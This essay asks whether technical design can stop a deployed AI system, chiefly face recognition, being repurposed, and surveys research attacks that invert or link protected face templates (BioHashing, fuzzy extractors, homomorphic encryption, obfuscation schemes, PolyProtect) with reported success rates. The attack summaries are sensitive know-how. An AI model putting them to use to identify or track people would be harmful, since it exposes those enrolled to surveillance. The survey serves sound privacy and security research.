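# Can technical purpose limitation stop a deployed AI system being repurposed later?

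## What is technical purpose limitation, and whom must it stop?

Technical purpose limitation is the attempt to build a computer system that works for one stated purpose and no other, so that the people it affects need not rely on the operator's word. The idea comes from privacy engineering, where the concern is personal data. It is harder to say whether it can carry over to artificial intelligence. A border agency or a hospital may deploy an AI system for a good reason and with public safeguards, and a later director or government may want to use it for something else. The question is whether the builders could have made that second use impossible.

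The usual safeguard is a promise about use, which lasts only as long as someone with authority over the system keeps it. Sometimes the promise fails even under the person who made it. In *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) told Singapore's parliament that he "had not thought of" the police's power to demand data when he gave assurances about the country's contact-tracing app. Fortune (2021) reported that police had used the app's data in a murder investigation.

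More often the promise fades as rules and officials change. In September 2018, US Customs and Border Protection announced face recognition at ports of entry, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In June 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* revealed, from leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using the same matching system through a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people inside the country. The tracking project also records WIRED's finding that the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both agencies, approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing its department-wide limits on face recognition. Because those limits were a policy, the department could withdraw them without breaking into anything.

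### The definition and its test

In *Designing for Data Protection*, a chapter written for humanitarian organisations, Troncoso and Lueks say that a system has technical purpose limitation if its technical design ensures that "the system as a whole can only be used for the stated purpose". An adversary can therefore see a piece of data only when showing it is part of that purpose. Troncoso and Lueks count everything needed to achieve the purpose as part of the system, including users' phones and not just a central server.

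Purpose limitation is best known as a rule of data protection law. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) summarises it as a duty to name a purpose in advance and stay compatible with it. Organisations usually comply through procedures: the operator holds data that would serve other purposes and promises not to use it for them. Under technical purpose limitation, the operator should never be able to use the data that way, even if it means harm. Designers commonly collect whatever might prove useful and then cut back to what the law allows. Troncoso and Lueks instead start from the purpose and add only what the system needs to work in practice.

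Some of what people call technical enforcement does not meet this standard. *AUTOPSY* (2025), a proposal for data from cars, uses encryption so that only parties with a legitimate purpose can decrypt selected records. Once they have decrypted the records, those parties can still use them for something else, and whoever issues the keys can issue more.

To decide whether a system qualifies, an evaluator first states its purpose as narrowly as the underlying problem allows. The evaluator then lists the risks, starting both from the data (whom could this record harm if it got out?) and from possible harms, including harms to groups, and asks whether each risk is inherent in the purpose or blocked by the design. Suppose an aid agency wants to stop anyone collecting two rations. Somebody has to learn that a given person has already collected one, so that risk is inherent in the purpose. The risks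 created by a central file of names, photographs and home villages are not inherent, because the agency could catch double claims without the file. Troncoso and Lueks's own example of an inherent risk is a contact-tracing app's warning, which reveals who is ill if the recipient met only one person that day.

If a risk is inherent, designers can either not build the system or build it and rely on policy. Other risks remain because nobody knows how to remove them, or because the known method is too slow to deploy. The definition is therefore an ideal that working systems approach, and Troncoso and Lueks acknowledge that practical designs may carry somewhat more risk than the purpose alone requires.

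If a system's purpose is broad enough, the system can pass the test without anyone cheating and still protect nobody, because almost any data becomes necessary to the purpose and every risk counts as inherent. Troncoso and Lueks mention the habit of adding "improving customer experience" to the purposes of even a simple torch app, which then justifies collecting the phone's battery level and the number of other apps running. Once such data are gathered in one place, nobody can predict everything an analyst might infer from them.

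Giving one system several narrow purposes can do the same damage, because a guarantee that suits one purpose may obstruct another. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) encountered this problem while working on face identification for aid distribution. Their method let one person have several stored records that nobody could connect to each other. This protected privacy but made it impossible to find people who had enrolled twice, so they turned to a single key shared by everyone enrolled. A system built for one purpose may also attract another. Troncoso and Lueks expect the owners of a system built to catch double claims to see it as an opportunity to optimise how they allocate resources. Their remedy is one system per purpose, which costs more.

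The test still has a gap, because the party that wants the system usually states the purpose, and no technology stops that party from stating a convenient one.

### Is function creep a fault or the normal case?

Function creep is the usual name for the spread of a system to new uses after its introduction. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) defines it as a change that transforms the "proper activity" of a data-processing system without anyone quite noticing, and that is contestable for that reason. Calling a change function creep is useful in an argument because it identifies what looked like ordinary growth as a change of kind and calls for a debate about it.

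In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that function creep is how face recognition and similar systems normally operate. They are "built to be repurposed", he writes, and the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. In his view, calling creep an exception suggests a degree of control that nobody has and hides the question of who decided which use was the proper one.

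He is equally critical of attempts to solve the problem through design. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou suggested that police analytics should pause when a new use might be incompatible with the old one, until a human clears it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can itself hurt people, such as those who can't get documents until the processing finishes. He also argues that the belief that design can control use is what enables creep. His most striking example involves no technical change. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data-analytics and defence firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which might suspect them of feeding data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to personal data.

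The criticism applies fully to the pausing system, where the operator's own staff decide whether to continue, so the limit still depends on the operator's policy. It is less convincing against the design that Troncoso and Lueks describe, since a new director cannot order staff to hand over data that the system never gathered. Kornweitz's claim that functionality has no boundary may well be true of a classifier or a large database, the systems he has in mind, but he does not show that it is true of every system. The Syrian case does show a real limit, though, because people act on what they believe a system can do, and a guarantee they cannot check will not reassure them.

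It is safer for a designer to start from Kornweitz's view and assume that somebody will want the second use. Koops's idea of a contestable change is still necessary, because some repurposing is good. Kornweitz cites Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. They found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending to measure need. He counts that audit as function creep put to good use, and a technical limit that blocked every unplanned use would have blocked it too.

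### Three routes to a new use

A few terms help describe what a person changes when they repurpose a system. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers, its weights. In face recognition, the network turns a photograph into a shorter list of numbers, the face embedding. *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) compared five networks, all of which produce lists of 512 numbers. Two photographs of the same person give lists that are close together, so the system declares a match if the distance between two lists is below a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the false match rate, the share of comparisons in which the system mistakes two different people for the same person. Lowering it increases the false non-match rate, the share in which the system fails to recognise the same person.

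A template is the record that a system keeps for later comparison. It may be the embedding itself or a protected template, which is a transformed or encrypted version stored in its place. Protection matters because researchers have used embeddings to reconstruct an approximation of the face and to infer traits such as sex, race, age and hair colour. Inversion means recovering an embedding or a face from a template closely enough to pass as the person. Linkage means matching a template to another template of the same person or to an ordinary photograph of them.

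The simplest way to repurpose such a system is to use its output for a new purpose. Matching a face takes the same calculation at a departure gate as on a pavement. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) describes a version for local police that, after a scan, displays either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, acknowledged at a congressional hearing that his department had used face recognition on protesters and had identified people who attended protests in both Oregon and New Jersey.

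An operator can also change the data or the settings. The police app searches more than 250 million government records, including visa records and records from the service that verifies international air travellers, and the department keeps the new photographs for 15 years. An operator can also loosen the threshold, or switch from checking a traveller against one passport photograph to searching a whole database. Technical obstacles may slow the operator down, but a large department has the resources to overcome them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes WIRED's report of a plan for one search engine across the department's agencies, for which engineers would probably have to convert old records, rebuild them with a new algorithm or write software to bridge the formats.

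The remaining route is to alter the model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does. In Kornweitz's example of a system that controls entry to company grounds, the employer can track attendance from the existing entry records without altering the model, but finding out who is wearing a face mask requires a model that has learned to recognise masks.

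A defence against one route may do nothing about another. Perfectly protected templates would still let a border system's matches serve the police.

### The outsider, the operator and the successor

How strong a restriction must be also depends on who wants to remove it. An outsider typically has a copy of some data and may know how the system works, but does not control the running machines. Ordinary business practices can expose such data. *DiffMI* (2025), a study of inversion, notes that many commercial services expose embeddings or similarity scores through their programming interfaces, and that firms often store embeddings unencrypted because they do not consider them sensitive.

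The present operator is in a much better position because it has the keys, the live system and the staff who maintain it. It can add records, change thresholds and pass results to anyone it likes. This matters even if the operator is honest, because a court or the police may compel it to do these things.

A successor is whoever takes over the system by law, sale or force. It inherits all the operator's technical powers and the employees who know how the restrictions work, but none of the operator's commitments. Only data that the operator never collected, or truly destroyed, is out of its reach. Encryption that would stop a thief could fail against a successor, because the successor also takes over the decryption key. In *A Deeper Dive*, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues rejected homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to compare templates while they stay encrypted, partly because nobody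 can guarantee the safe storage of the key in a volatile humanitarian setting.

Troncoso and Lueks's definition covers all three adversaries because it makes no exception for whoever is in charge. Research on template protection has a narrower aim, which is mainly to protect face information when someone compromises a database.

### Why begin with faces?

Even so, face templates are a good place to test technical purpose limitation, because their designers make a definite claim that others can try to refute. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) lists the goals of the international standard ISO/IEC 24745 as irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability. Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the embedding or a recognisable face from a protected template. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether two protected templates belong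 to the same person. Renewability means that the operator can replace a compromised template, which matters because people can't change their faces as they would a password.

Researchers have also spent years publicly attacking each other's schemes and reporting how often the attacks succeed, and they have become careful about defining success. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues use "worst-case attacker" for the most powerful attacker discovered so far, and expect to revise the term when someone finds a stronger one. A claim of irreversibility therefore covers only the attackers known when it was made, which is a problem for a safeguard that has to outlast its makers.

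General AI models, such as those that write text and code on request, differ from face templates in ways that mostly make purpose limitation harder. A template exists for comparison, so an experimenter can count how often a recovered embedding passes as the right person. A general model has no single function to test in this way, and its developers sell it on its flexibility. Troncoso and Lueks warn that a designer can guarantee little when a purpose has to remain flexible. An attacker also has to recover the fact about a person that a template hides, whereas someone who holds a model's weights already has what they need and only has to change how the model behaves. Broken templates would show how well a narrow promise, with a standard behind it and numbers to test it by, holds up against people trying to break it, but they would not prove that restrictions on models must break, since the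 mechanisms have little in common.

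## How are face templates protected, and where has the protection failed?

Face templates can't be protected by hashing in the way passwords can. A website can store a hash of a password, a scrambled value that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password, and compare hashes at each log-in. This works because people type exactly the same password every time. Two photographs of one face never give exactly the same embedding, and a good hash function turns even a tiny difference in its input into a completely different output. Ordinary encryption has the same problem, so a system that relied on it would have to decrypt each template before every comparison. According to *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (Rathgeb, Kolberg and colleagues, 2023), researchers have spent more than two decades looking for transformations that hide the embedding and still allow an approximate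 comparison.

### What the standards require

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Biometric information protection* (2022), is stricter than the short definitions of its three properties suggest. Irreversibility means that someone who knows the protected template cannot use it to determine "any information" about the biometric data behind it. A template that hides the face but reveals the person's age therefore fails. Unlinkability means that nobody can link templates "to each other or to the subject(s) from whom they were derived". On a plain reading, this includes linking a template to an ordinary photograph of the person. Renewability means that the operator can make many unlinkable templates from one person's photographs, each of which still recognises that person. Data that a system has to decrypt before comparing do not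 count as a protected identifier.

Rathgeb and colleagues add that a scheme can achieve unlinkability only if it mixes in a random secret. Without one, every database would run the same public calculation on a face and get much the same result. Meeting the standard therefore requires a key, so it matters who keeps it.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), covers how to measure a scheme's accuracy, the probability of a successful attack and the amount of information a compromised template leaks. The results depend on what the attacker knows. In the naive model, the attacker knows nothing about the scheme and has no large collection of biometric data. In the general model, the attacker knows the whole algorithm and may hold protected templates from one or more databases, but lacks the secrets. In the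 full-disclosure model, the attacker has the secrets too. Researchers commonly use the general model, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even when everything except the key is public. For technical purpose limitation, the full-disclosure model matters more, because it describes an operator who holds the keys and any successor who inherits them.

Designers have often claimed these properties without testing them. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021), in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, surveyed the published schemes and found that nearly all had been tested for recognition accuracy, while the claims of irreversibility and unlinkability rested mostly on theory or a passing remark. In their table, 11 of 40 entries had experimental support for irreversibility, and even fewer had it for unlinkability. They also thought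 most of the results would be difficult for other researchers to reproduce.

### Unprotected embeddings

*DiffMI* is good evidence against relying on embeddings by themselves to protect faces. Many engineers once did so because people can't interpret an embedding's 512 numbers, and embeddings from different recognition models can't be compared directly. The *DiffMI* attack rebuilt faces from embeddings alone and succeeded in 84 to 93% of cases against recognition models designed to resist such attacks. It used an existing face generator and needed no retraining for each new target. The test of success included whether other recognition models also matched the rebuilt face to the right person.

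Linkage is even easier because it doesn't require rebuilding the face. Anyone with the same recognition model can compute the embedding of a photograph and measure its distance from the stored one. Every protection scheme tries to let the system make this comparison while preventing unauthorized people from making it.

### Keyed transformations

One family of schemes mixes the embedding with a secret key and compares the mixtures. BioHashing, a simple and popular example, combines the embedding with random vectors generated from the key and reduces the result to a string of ones and zeros. MLP-Hash passes the embedding through a neural network with random weights. If a template leaks, the operator issues a new key and computes a new template. The protection depends on the key staying secret or the transformation destroying so much information that the key doesn't help an attacker.

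Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's *Breaking Template Protection* (2024) tested whether an attacker could rebuild a usable face from a leaked protected template. They assumed the attacker knew the protection scheme completely and had its secret key, including the decryption key when the scheme was homomorphic encryption. The attacker also knew the inner workings of the recognition model, or at least those of another one, and could feed a rebuilt face into the system without using the camera. They measured success by submitting the rebuilt faces to an unprotected system that used the same recognition model, set to a false match rate of 0.1%.

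The table gives the share of rebuilt faces that the system accepted for each of three collections of test photographs. Each range covers the results for six recognition models.

| Protection, with the key known | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioHashing | 89–100% | 56–93% | 45–77% |
| MLP-Hash | 48–86% | 24–78% | 12–45% |
| Homomorphic encryption | 96–100% | 61–96% | 53–82% |

MLP-Hash destroyed some information, which is why its figures are lowest. Encryption destroys almost none, because it is designed to let the key holder recover the data. Knowing the inner workings of the target's recognition model hardly helped the attacker. In most cases, though, the more accurate the model was at recognising people, the easier its protected templates were to invert.

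These results apply when the key has leaked, and don't show how well an attacker with only a stolen template would do. The attacker also has to train a separate network for each key, so one network is enough if everyone enrolled shares a key, but every template needs a new one if each person has their own key. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel think other reconstruction methods could remove this obstacle, though they did not try them.

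A transformation that resists inversion can still fail the standard's "any information" requirement. In *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks*, Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues examined three transformations, including PolyProtect, again assuming that the attacker knows the method and each user's parameters. They report that the transformations counter inversion effectively but still allow a classifier to infer a person's age, gender and ethnicity. That may be the more serious leak for an aid agency or a border force, because a later official could sort a population by ethnicity without reconstructing anyone's face. Adding random noise to the embeddings hid these traits but made identity checks less accurate.

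### Fuzzy extractors

A fuzzy extractor is meant to protect faces as a hash protects passwords, with no key for the operator to guard. In one classic design, the fuzzy commitment, the system enrols a person by picking a random codeword *c* from a set of well-separated points. It stores a hash of *c* and the difference between the face embedding *x* and the codeword, *s = x − c*, then discards both *x* and *c*. A later photograph gives a slightly different embedding *x′*, and the system computes *x′ − s*, which equals *c + (x′ − x)*. If both photographs show the same person, *x′ − x* is small, so the result is close to *c* and an error-correcting procedure can recover *c* exactly. The system then hashes the recovered codeword and compares it with the stored hash. If the photographs show different people, the result is usually closer to another codeword, so the hashes differ.

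The design relies on the stored difference *s* revealing nothing useful. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) tested that assumption on schemes designed for the kind of distance that modern face recognition uses. Their attacker has everything the server stores permanently, can query the protected system and has a public collection of face photographs containing none of the victims. They trained the attack on one collection of photographs and tested it on 1,000 people from each of three. Between 61% and 99.8% of the rebuilt faces were close enough to pass as the enrolled person, depending on the scheme and the collection.

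The assumption fails because faces are not spread evenly through the space of possible embeddings. One of the schemes, Facial-FE, uses the codeword nearest to the embedding, so the stored difference is a kind of remainder. This is like hiding the pounds in several hundred shop prices and publishing the pence. The pence might reveal a good deal about the pounds, because real prices, unlike random ones, follow patterns. Choosing the codeword at random, as the classic design does, did not remove the leak.

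An earlier inversion attack had succeeded against that randomised version only 0.8% of the time, which would have suggested that the scheme worked. The new attack succeeded in about two out of three cases on the same photographs, so a scheme that resists one attack may still fail against another.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a replacement called Snapper-FE, which rounds the embedding to a nearby codeword, splits the codeword into 21 blocks and stores only a hash of each block, not a difference. A new photograph passes if at least four blocks match. Every inversion attack they tried against it did no better than submitting a stranger's face at random. Protection made matching less accurate. Across the three collections, the false non-match rate rose from between 6 and 23% without protection to between 11 and 33%, and the false match rate rose from about 1% to between 4 and 5%. Taking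 several photographs at log-in and going by the majority reduced these rates to below 8% and below 2%, respectively. Prabhakar and colleagues also prove the scheme secure if each block of a real face's codeword is unpredictable enough even to someone who knows the blocks before it. Nobody has measured whether real faces meet that condition, and they leave it to future work.

At best, Snapper-FE protects against inversion but not linkage. The stored record contains everything the system needs to check whether a photograph matches, so anyone who obtains the record can run the same check. A thief can also test guesses against a stolen password hash, but a good password is hard to guess, while photographs of most people's faces are already online.

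### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption deals with that weakness by making the comparison depend on a key. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and obtains an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In principle this loses no accuracy, because the system would do the same calculation on unencrypted data. It used to be too slow for practical use, and much of the research has gone into speeding it up. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel state that the protection depends on keeping the decryption key secret, because anyone who gets the key can undo the protection completely. The Idiap experiments later confirmed this.

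Designers therefore store the encrypted templates on the server and keep the key on the sensor that photographs the person, so a break-in at the server yields nothing readable. Early systems of this kind gave the sensor a similarity score, but researchers soon found that these scores leak the template. Newer systems return only whether the person passed, which is the least a recognition system can disclose and still be useful.

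*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, January 2026) showed that yes-or-no answers alone are enough to recover a protected face template. The system accepts any embedding within a fixed distance of the stored one, so the accepted embeddings fill a sphere centred on the stored one. Each answer places one more point inside or outside the sphere, and enough answers determine its centre. For embeddings of 512 numbers, recovering a template almost exactly took about 10,400 attempts on average when the system had a false match rate of 1%, and about 11,300 at 0.1%. When the system gave out scores, 513 attempts or fewer were enough.

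Rahimi and colleagues then rebuilt faces from the recovered templates, and these passed the original system at least 99% of the time. This was the easiest test, because it used the same photograph and the same recognition model. Success fell to between 34 and 80% against a different photograph of the person on a system with a different model. The attacker must also be able to submit embeddings directly, including artificial ones that no camera would produce, which means controlling the sensor or the software behind it. The experiment calculated the yes-or-no answers without running the full encrypted decision, so its two-second runtime is a poor guide to how long an attack on a working system would take. Rahimi and colleagues expect the result to hold for any protection that keeps recognition accurate, which seems right given the geometry, but they tested it only on systems that use homomorphic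 encryption.

Encryption still protects the templates from a thief who copies only the server's database, since the copy contains only ciphertext. To limit the damage from a leaked key, Kaushik and colleagues propose combining encryption with one of the transformations, so that someone who decrypts the record finds a transformed template instead of the embedding. This is a sensible second layer against a thief, but an operator who has the key and the transformation's parameters can get past both.

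### Hiding the picture: FaceLinkGen

The remaining family of schemes is designed to make a face unrecognisable to people but still recognisable to machines. The user's phone or computer distorts the photograph, typically by removing the broad shapes and shading that people rely on, and sends only the distorted version to the recognition service. These schemes were originally meant to protect people from the service provider itself, so they are more relevant to purpose limitation than schemes that guard only against theft.

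In *FaceLinkGen* (February 2026), Guo and Du attacked three recent systems of this kind: PartialFace, MinusFace and FracFace, all presented at leading computer vision and machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. In the main experiment, the attacker can run the conversion on photographs of their choice but doesn't know how it works inside. This is realistic because the conversion runs on users' devices, and the provider knows how it works anyway. Guo and Du used photographs converted this way to train a network that turns a protected template into an ordinary face embedding. Training took under two hours on one graphics processor and cost between $0.80 and $1.60 for each system.

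Once the embedding is recovered, an attacker can link a template to a photograph by ordinary comparison. For all three systems, the attacker could tell whether a template and a different photograph showed the same person with more than 98.5% accuracy. Picking the right person out of a collection of 2,115 images was harder. Matching one ordinary photograph to another succeeded only 88% of the time, partly because the collection contains mislabelled pictures, and matching a photograph to a protected template succeeded 82 to 86% of the time. Linking templates from different systems succeeded 73 to 81% of the time. An outsider with two leaked databases could therefore have combined them, even though the two systems use different methods.

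Guo and Du also generated new faces from the recovered embeddings and submitted them to Face++, a commercial face verification service. With up to five attempts per person, the service accepted more than 96% of them as the original person. At its strictest setting, with a stated error rate of one in 100,000, it still accepted more than 90%. A check with Amazon's service on 700 images gave 92 to 99%. A simple classifier could also infer personal traits from the embeddings. It got gender right 82 to 88% of the time, was off by six to eight years on age, and picked the right one of seven racial categories 50 to 60% of the time.

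Guo and Du then repeated the experiment with an attacker who cannot run the conversion, knows nothing about it and has only 30 matched pairs of photograph and template to check the results against. A single network, trained on a crude imitation of what the protected images look like, still matched people correctly more than 92% of the time on all three systems. Face++ accepted more than 94% of the generated faces, but Amazon's service accepted only 45 to 57%, which Guo and Du attribute to a stricter standard or greater sensitivity to AI-generated images. The results are strong evidence that such an attacker can link people, but they are mixed on whether the attacker can produce a usable face.

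The designers had believed their systems were safe because they had measured how well an attacker could reconstruct the original photograph, using scores that compare two pictures pixel by pixel or patch by patch. These scores have little to do with identity. Guo and Du compared a face with a version that an anonymisation program had altered. The two pictures scored 0.84 out of 1 for structural similarity but 0.008 for identity similarity, as measured by a recognition model. Two unaltered photographs of one person scored 0.24 for structural similarity and 0.59 for identity similarity.

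A photograph records a person's identity along with the lighting, angle, expression and background. The protection keeps the identity information, because recognition depends on it, and discards much of the rest. An attacker who tries to reconstruct the exact photograph therefore gets a blur. The designers took the blur as proof of privacy, but an attacker could still recover the identity by targeting it directly. FracFace reported 100% protection on a measure of how much of the image's frequency content its method disrupts, but Guo and Du found that the method protected 1.5% of a set of synthetic faces.

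All three are academic systems, and Guo and Du draw no conclusions about commercial products. They told the designers about the attacks before submitting the paper and have withheld the attack code. They leave open whether the second attack would work on methods that distort images in some other way. The more general finding, that machines can extract an identity from a template they can recognise, probably doesn't depend on the kind of distortion.

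### Why recognition implies linkage

That finding follows from the purpose of a template, which is to recognise its owner. Suppose a protected template has a false non-match rate of *f* and a false match rate of *m*. Someone who can run the comparison tries *N* photographs, one of which shows the owner. The owner's photograph matches with probability 1 − *f*, and about *m* × (*N* − 1) photographs of strangers match too. With *m* at 0.1% and 10,000 photographs, the resulting list contains about ten strangers and, most likely, the owner. This search uses the template's ordinary comparison on photographs the owner never agreed to have compared, so it doesn't require inverting the template or breaking its encryption.

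No scheme can therefore be unlinkable to someone who can run the comparison. Strictly, if irreversibility means revealing no information at all, no scheme can be irreversible to them either, because a match reveals something about the face behind the template. Guo and Du read the standard as forbidding links between templates but not links between a face and a template, and suspect that this was a concession to the needs of verification. The standard's definition of unlinkability looks broader than that. On either reading, a scheme can be unlinkable only to people who cannot run the comparison.

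More accurate face recognition hinders attackers who have no photograph of the person but helps those who do. Without a photograph, an attacker has to try strangers' faces until one happens to match, so a lower false match rate makes the attack harder. Rathgeb and colleagues express this protection in bits, like the length of an encryption key, as −log₂ of the false match rate. A rate of 0.01% is worth about 13 bits, or some 10,000 attempts, which is tiny by the standards of modern cryptography. For an attacker with photographs, such as a police force with a passport database, a lower false match rate means fewer strangers among the matches.

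A single comparison reveals very little about the embedding, so inverting a template takes more than one. Rathgeb and colleagues argue that, for most schemes, a single false match gives an attacker a starting point for recovering the original data through further comparisons. The experiments with yes-or-no answers measured how many comparisons this takes. A scheme's resistance to inversion therefore depends partly on how many comparisons an attacker can make, and on whether they can submit artificial embeddings or must present a face to a camera.

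The protection depends on who can compare a face with the stored template and, where there is a key, who holds it. With a fuzzy extractor, anyone who has the stored record can make the comparison. With the obfuscation systems, anyone who can imitate the conversion can make it. Keyed transformations and homomorphic encryption improve on both because only the key holder can make the comparison, but the key holder is usually the operator.

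### Keys, query limits and real attackers

The studies described here all used research code and public photographs, not a live service. The Idiap experiments gave the attacker the key, and several studies let the attacker bypass the camera, so defenders of template protection can fairly say that laboratory attackers know more than real ones. *DiffMI* lists some large leaks of biometric data, including those at US Customs and Border Protection, the access-control platform BioStar 2 and the Australian firm Outabox, but a leak only gives an attacker data to work with. None of the studies documents anyone inverting protected templates outside a laboratory. This is only limited reassurance, because anyone who did so would have little reason to announce it. The camera may not be much of an obstacle either, since Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed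 photograph could unlock a large share of the smartphones on sale.

The reply is convincing about thieves but much less so about repurposing. The operator and any successor do have the key, the algorithm and access behind the camera, as was assumed in the laboratory, and they may have the photographs as well.

Limits on queries have the same weakness, because they are settings on the operator's server that the operator or a successor can quickly remove. While they are in place, they restrict customers and thieves. Locking an account after a few failures would stop an attack that needs 10,000 attempts, and monitoring might catch an attacker who spread the attempts out. Query limits don't prevent linkage, since checking one suspect's photograph against one template takes a single query.

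If two databases use different keys, nobody can match their templates directly, so a leak from a bank doesn't expose the customers of a clinic. In *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) argue that designers hardly need a protection scheme for this. They trained ten copies of the same recognition model on the same data and found that the copies were equally accurate but produced incompatible embeddings. Embeddings of one person from different copies were typically less similar than embeddings of two strangers from the same copy. An operator could therefore cancel a stolen template by moving that person to another copy. They offer this as an answer to the common complaint, written into an Illinois privacy law, that people whose biometrics leak have no recourse.

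This is convincing as a form of renewability because the stolen list of numbers does stop working. It is weaker as a defence against linkage or inversion. Bhatta and colleagues compared the embeddings directly, whereas Guo and Du trained a network, for about a dollar, to translate from one format to another. Bhatta and colleagues also reason that inverting an embedding requires precise knowledge of how the model was trained, but the attack in *DiffMI* also works for someone who can only query the model. Bowyer sits on the advisory board of the face verification company FaceTec, though the paper notes that its results do not necessarily relate to the company's products.

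Separate keys prevent records in two databases from being linked only while different people hold the keys. An operator with both keys and one photograph of a person can find that person in each database and link the two records. This matters for repurposing because a government that merges two agencies acquires both sets of keys.

Letting each person hold their own key, or the template itself, does constrain the operator. The ISO/IEC standard includes models in which a token such as a smart card stores the template and carries out the comparison. If nobody keeps the enrolment photographs, the operator has nothing to search, and a successor would have to photograph everyone again. This works for a passport gate or a phone, where the person asks to be recognised, but not for an agency that wants to find people who have enrolled twice. The agency has to compare each newcomer with everyone already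 enrolled, including people who do not want to be found.

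## What happened to PolyProtect when attackers improved and the task changed?

PolyProtect is a keyed transformation for face embeddings. *Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) proposed it as a way to protect people who unlock a phone with their face. Its designers, at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, wanted templates to stay irreversible even if an attacker knew every parameter, including the keys. The same group later ran the most damaging test of the scheme, an attack that inverted most of its templates. Five years after the original proposal, the designers were adapting PolyProtect to catch people who register twice for aid.

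### How the transformation works

PolyProtect takes the numbers of an embedding five at a time and turns each group into a single number. For a group *v1* to *v5*, the result is

*p1 = c1·v1^e1 + c2·v2^e2 + c3·v3^e3 + c4·v4^e4 + c5·v5^e5*

The coefficients *c1* to *c5* are different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents *e1* to *e5* are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. Together they make up the key. In the original design, each person has their own key, which the system uses for every group in that person's embedding.

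An invented group, (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, 0.3, −0.1), might have coefficients (10, −20, 30, 5, −40) and exponents (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The five terms are then 1, −0.8, 0.00375, 0.0405 and 0.0004, which add up to about 0.245. The system stores 0.245 and discards the original five numbers. When the person returns, the system transforms the new embedding with the same key and compares the two protected templates directly, much as it would compare ordinary embeddings.

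The operator chooses how many numbers each group shares with the next. If they share none, an embedding of 512 numbers becomes a template of 103. If they share three, the template has 255 numbers, and if they share four, it has 508. A longer template keeps more information about the face, which makes recognition more accurate but also makes inversion easier.

### Infinitely many solutions, but one close enough

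The original argument for irreversibility is that an attacker has too few equations to recover the embedding. Without overlap, an attacker who has the template and the key has 103 equations in 512 unknowns. That leaves 409 degrees of freedom, so in theory infinitely many embeddings would produce the same template. In the small example, the group (0.0245, 0, 0, 0, 0) also gives 0.245, and an attacker can't tell from the template which group was the real one. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel chose groups of five partly because no general formula solves polynomial equations of degree five or higher.

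The counting is correct, but an attacker doesn't need the exact embedding, because a recognition system accepts any embedding that is close enough. The attacker can also rule out most of the infinitely many solutions, because the numbers in real embeddings fall within a limited range and some values are much more common than others. A computer can therefore start from a plausible guess and improve it. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel acknowledged in 2021 that an attacker might settle for an approximation and tested how often the attacker could find one.

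Their results show that the counting argument gives little assurance by itself. They used embeddings of 128 numbers, so an overlap of four gave 124 equations in 128 unknowns. The equations had no unique solution, but the attack still recovered a usable embedding about 95% of the time. With an overlap of three, it succeeded 15% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%, and with smaller overlaps, 1% of the time or less. They concluded that an overlap of two would usually be the best compromise, and that templates made this way were practically irreversible.

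A test in a more demanding setting seemed to confirm this. In *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that would run offline on cheap phones. The team came from the biometrics organisation Simprints, Idiap and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They assumed that a thief could extract everything from a stolen device, including the keys, and chose PolyProtect over hashing and homomorphic encryption. They tested it on photographs of 942 people from a field project in Ethiopia, using groups of seven numbers instead of five. The attack inverted at most 0.02% of templates at overlaps up to four, and reached 98% only at the maximum overlap of six. On that evidence, an aid agency could reasonably have considered the scheme irreversible at sensible settings.

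### The stronger attack

In May 2026, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues showed that these reassuring figures had depended on a weak attack. An embedding is like an arrow in 512-dimensional space, and recognition systems often compare only the arrows' directions. The earlier attack targeted both direction and length. The new one focused on direction and came much closer to the original embeddings. The team ran both attacks on the same templates and checked that the change of target, not a change of software, explained the improvement.

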